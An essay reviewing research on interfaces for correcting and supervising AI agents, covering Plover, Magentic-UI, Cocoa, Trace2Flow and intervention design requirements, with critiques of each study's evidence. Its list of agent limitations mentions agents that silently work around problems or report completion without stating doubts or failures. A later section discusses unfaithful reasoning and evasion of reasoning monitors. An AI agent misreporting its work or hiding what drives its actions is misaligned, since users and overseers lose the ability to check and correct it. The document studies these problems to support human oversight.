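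Professional developers have the same trouble. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sheng and colleagues, who found raw logs verbose and hard to use for diagnosis, and by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers rarely monitored coding agents in real time and more often reviewed the work afterwards. Magentic-UI groups actions under the step they belong to and collapses each finished step, but many of the 12 people who tried it still found long histories overwhelming.

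### Plover and the editable plan

Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, have users inspect and correct the agent's plan instead of its log. Their system, Plover, controls a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They illustrate the problem with an analyst whose agent copies figures from a spreadsheet and a PDF into a long form on an old reporting website. The analyst runs into five limitations of ordinary agents:

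- Opaque planning: the agent starts clicking without first showing a plan that the analyst could check.
- Silent adaptation: an unexpected dialog box appears, and the agent works around it without showing what it changed or why.
- Weak grounding for correction: the agent types a number into the wrong box, and the analyst has no way to point at the right one.
- All-or-nothing correction: the analyst types a correction, and the agent rewrites the whole workflow, including the parts that were fine.
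- Weak verification: the agent reports that it has finished without mentioning its doubts or any failures along the way.

Plover keeps the plan on the screen and turns every correction into a change to that plan. Let C be the completed steps and U the unfinished ones. A correction changes the plan from

(C, U) to (C, U′)

so the planner can rewrite one unfinished step, a few of them or all of them, but never the completed ones. It favours the smallest change that fits the correction, much as Fox and colleagues' planner repaired an old plan instead of starting again.

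The analyst can edit a step directly, type guidance in ordinary words, or mark a screenshot. A marked screenshot works as follows:

1. The analyst circles the correct box, perhaps adding a short note.
2. The software calculates the smallest rectangle that contains all the marks and sends it to the planner with the screenshot.
3. The planner gives the marks priority over the words and proposes new unfinished steps. For example, "enter the total" might become "enter the total in the marked box".
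4. The analyst compares the proposal with the current plan and approves it, and the agent continues.

Protecting the completed steps preserves the record of what happened, including mistakes. If the agent has already entered the wrong number in the form, the planner has to add a step that replaces it. Once the agent has submitted the form, replacing the number may be impossible.

Plover also proposes a correction by itself when the agent seems stuck, which it judges by repeated actions and a screen that barely changes. It requires both signs because a repeated click may be a sensible retry and a still screen may only be loading. Plover then halts the step, marks it as failed and suggests a different one with a short reason.

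### Whether Plover's corrections work

Six people from a university, all with experience of agents or similar automation, tried an early prototype of Plover in a user study. They spent 30 to 60 minutes on a task while thinking aloud, and corrected an error that the researchers had planted. All six found marking a screenshot more precise than words alone for pointing at something. Several were unsure how their marks would change the plan, and one mistook a proposed replacement plan for additions to the current one. Two found it mentally taxing to go through the steps one by one. The researchers redesigned the interface in response but did not report a user study of the new version.

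The results on successful correction come from an expert, the paper's first author. The researchers took 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of office and web tasks. Twelve succeeded when run again without help. The first author then repeated the other 26 and intervened where needed.

| Result without help | Tasks | Completed with help | Partly completed with help | Failed with help |
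|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly completed | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Tasks needed about two interventions on average, each typically taking less than half a minute. Venkatesan and colleagues present this as an upper bound on performance, since an ordinary user would be slower to see what had gone wrong.

Even as an upper bound, the result lacks a comparison with unaided retries. All 38 tasks had failed in earlier tests, yet nearly a third succeeded on the unaided run, so some of the remaining 26 might have succeeded on another attempt without help. The researchers also didn't try correcting the same failures through an ordinary chat window. The test is good evidence that a person can rescue many failed runs with short corrections, but it doesn't show how much the visible plan contributed.

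Two of the three tasks that still failed started from a bad plan and then drifted further, so errors spread through several dependent steps before anyone corrected them. An operator would probably have done better to question those plans before the agent began.

### Planning together and handing over control

Magentic-UI requires its user to accept a plan before the agent runs anything. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes the plan as a list of ordinary sentences, which the user can edit or ask the agent to change. Once the plan is running, the user can pause the agent at any point or take control immediately by clicking inside its browser. The user then tells the agent what they changed and lets it resume.

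Mozannar and colleagues tested an agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, both alone and with a language model playing the user. The agent alone answered 30.3 per cent correctly. With a simulated user that had seen a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks.

Part of that gain of almost 22 percentage points may have come from the simulated user's own answers. When the agent gave no final answer, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks, the simulated user supplied one. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper can improve an agent's performance a lot, but it does not show that real people would notice the same problems or give equally good advice.

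The 12 real users supervised three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They found the plans easy to edit and often changed them to suit their preferences. But the ten who tried to change a plan after the agent had started had mixed success, and one complained that the agent appeared to have "a set idea" and would not adapt to a new option. This fits the InterruptBench results, in which agents often failed tasks even after receiving a clear update. The study gathered opinions and observations but did not count successful corrections.

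*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between user and agent more explicitly. It helps scientists search and summarise research papers from inside a document. The user assigns each step of the plan to the agent or to themselves, and the agent pauses when it reaches one of the user's steps. Users can also run one step at a time, correct its output (for example, by adding a paper the agent missed) and rerun the step before later steps depend on it.

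Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat window connected to the same agent. They rated Cocoa higher for ease of steering, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, but ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. They spent 34 per cent of the session inspecting outputs with Cocoa, compared with 54 per cent with the chat window, and spent more of it changing outputs. Feng and colleagues measured perceived control, so it is unclear whether participants caught more mistakes with Cocoa. The shorter inspection time could equally mean that they missed some.

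| | Plover | Magentic-UI | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the plan | Edit steps, type guidance or mark a screenshot | Edit steps or type a message | Edit, add, delete or reassign steps |
| Taking over | Use the computer directly, though the plan does not record what the user did | Use the agent's browser, then describe the changes | Assign a step to oneself |
| Redoing a finished step | Only by adding a new step | Four of the 12 users asked for this | Correct its output or run it again |
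| Who corrected the agent in tests | The first author | A language model and 12 users | 16 researchers |
| What the tests measured | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with the language model, opinions of the users | Perceived control, ease of use and usefulness |

Most participants in Cocoa's lab study assigned every step to the agent, including steps it had suggested they do themselves, partly out of curiosity and partly because the session was short. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and divided the steps between themselves and the agent more deliberately.

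### Which information helps people find errors

Wu and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether an interface helps ordinary users notice mistakes. Their prototype, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's finished run into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the arrows show where its data went next. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun it.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only a chat window that showed the request, a list of completed steps and the final output. Every run contained an error, either in the request or in what the agent did. The table shows how often participants correctly judged that the task had not succeeded.

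| Error | Chat window only | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added all the customer reviews instead of only the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

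The diagram helped most when the error changed the diagram's structure, such as a missing branch or a misdirected arrow. It helped least with the fictional place, because the steps were in the right order and only the content was wrong. To catch that error, the user had to read the CV and question its content.

People who compared sources also judged correctly more often. Those who checked only the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. They typically saw that the expected files existed and looked no further. One compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Those who looked at both the output and the diagram but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who compared information across sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose their own way of checking, so some of this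 difference may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject sound work. They also don't show that a diagram is better than a full log, because the chat window did not include one.

Participants then did a related task, either by adapting the diagram or by rewriting the earlier request. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with the request. The difference was not significant, and both methods took similar amounts of time. Nine participants preferred the diagram, six the request, and five said it depended. Those who liked the diagram could see exactly where a small change belonged and could test that step before running the rest. Rewriting the request was easier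 when a change affected most of the task.

Users can save a corrected diagram instead of explaining the correction again each time, but any errors they missed are saved with it. Even with the diagram, people misjudged 8 of the 23 runs, and reusing a diagram from one of those runs could repeat the mistake.

### What products offer and what good controls need

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, Cursor and research prototypes. They found six recurring patterns that regulators might require.

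| Pattern | What the user can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Follow the work step by step | Too much detail, or reasoning that misleads |
| Transfer of control | Pause the agent or take over | Actions already in progress may be hard to stop cleanly |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly while the agent uses a sensitive site, such as a bank's | The user may stop paying attention |
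| Custom rules | Decide when the agent must ask | The agent may misread an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers may bury the option in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | See that the agent is working in an isolated environment | Few systems show whether the isolation is still intact |

The survey did not count how many systems offered each pattern or test whether the controls worked. It also describes products as they were in 2025, and defaults such as Claude Code's approval settings have since changed. Its most useful observation for intervention is that the usefulness of a pause button depends on how well the software handles a half-finished action.

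*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) sets out what intervention controls should do. It uses "intervention" more narrowly than most writers do, to mean a temporary change after which the system returns to normal. Its example is a lorry's automatic brake, which some drivers switch off when cars merge in front of them and then forget to switch on again. A better button would suspend the brake for a preset time and signal when it was active again.

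Herrmann's main requirements are as follows:

- The user can easily get the information needed to decide whether to intervene, including the likely effects.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention starts and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls are quick to reach, and the user can quickly end the intervention and undo its effects if necessary.
- The software records each intervention, ideally with the user's reason, so that somebody can fix a problem that keeps coming back.
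- The user can correct what the system perceives, how it decides or what it does, without having to take over all three.

If a user types "don't email any clients until I've checked the price list" to a language-model agent, nothing on the screen shows whether the restriction is still in force. It may also be lost without notice during compaction, when earlier conversation is summarized to save space. An interface could display the restriction beside the plan, with a button to lift it, while the software that runs the email tool enforces it.

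Automatic resumption is not always safe, so a timer should restore whichever state does less harm. In the lorry example, it should switch the brake back on because the brake protects people. But an agent that someone has stopped from deleting email should stay stopped until that person returns.

Herrmann notes that no empirical studies have derived requirements of this kind, and the examples come from cars, smart homes and warehouses. The list is a sensible starting point for designers, but nobody has shown that following it makes agents easier to correct.

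### Whether visible reasoning shows what drives the agent

Many interfaces display the language model's written reasoning so that users can see the agent's reasons, which are the second level of the SAT model. A route planner's reasons are the weights it used in its calculation, whereas a language model's written reasoning is more text from the model, which can be plausible but leave out something that affected the choice.

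According to the survey of interfaces, visible reasoning is useful only if it is faithful to the process behind the agent's actions. The survey cites *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that models' stated reasoning does not always reflect their thinking. Researchers can test for omissions by adding an influence, such as a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

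The survey also cites Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to evade monitoring when they need written reasoning to do the task. An agent's written reasoning for a long calculation may therefore be more informative than its explanation for picking one shop over another, a choice it could have made without writing anything.

The more often an agent's reasoning omits improper influences, the less a user can rely on reasoning that looks clean. Suppose that an improper influence, such as an advertisement on a web page, affects 10 of every 100 runs, and that the reasoning mentions it in four of those 10. The reasoning then looks clean in 96 runs, six of which are affected, so reading it has reduced the risk in an apparently clean run from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the reasoning mentioned the influence in nine of the 10 affected runs, the risk would fall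 to about 1 per cent.

Users therefore have good reason to pause an agent when its reasoning contains a worrying sentence, but the absence of one is only weak reason to let it continue. Before the agent makes a payment or deletes something, the user should check the action it is about to take and the evidence it relied on, such as the seller's actual web address.

A plan has an advantage over reasoning, at least in a system like Plover, because the software that acts takes its steps from the plan, so changing a step changes the agent's instructions. The plan can still describe the agent's actions only loosely. Mozannar and colleagues found that their agents often did more within a step than its description implied, and on three of their four benchmarks the median plan had only two steps. A user who approves "find the charger and add it to the basket" has approved very little about how the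 agent will do it.

### When more visibility is worth the time

Looking at an agent's work takes time, and the best moment to look is usually early. If a mistake in one step spoils everything after it, and the user would otherwise notice only at the end, checking that step saves time when

p × time to redo the later steps > time to check

where p is the probability that the step is wrong. Suppose a task has five steps of four minutes each, every step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a check takes one minute.

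| Check after step | Later work at risk | Expected saving | Worth a one-minute check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Yes |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 0.8 minutes | No |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 0.4 minutes | No |

Some of Cocoa's users did this without calculating anything, correcting a list of papers before the agent summarised them. Others let every step run while they read, because they could still go back. The calculation leaves out irreversible steps, which should be checked wherever they occur. It also assumes that the user will notice the mistake at the end, which Wu and colleagues' results make doubtful.

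Agents can also interrupt users too often. Half of Magentic-UI's 12 users thought the agent did not need to ask before adding something to a shopping basket, while four said it should ask before paying. Several also disliked having to approve a plan change they had just requested. Needless prompts like these lead to approval fatigue, and designers can remove them without hiding anything important.

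False confidence is harder to prevent through design. One Magentic-UI user felt comfortable letting tasks run in the background because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. The same user noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The interface had shown the problem clearly, and the user could have corrected it in seconds.
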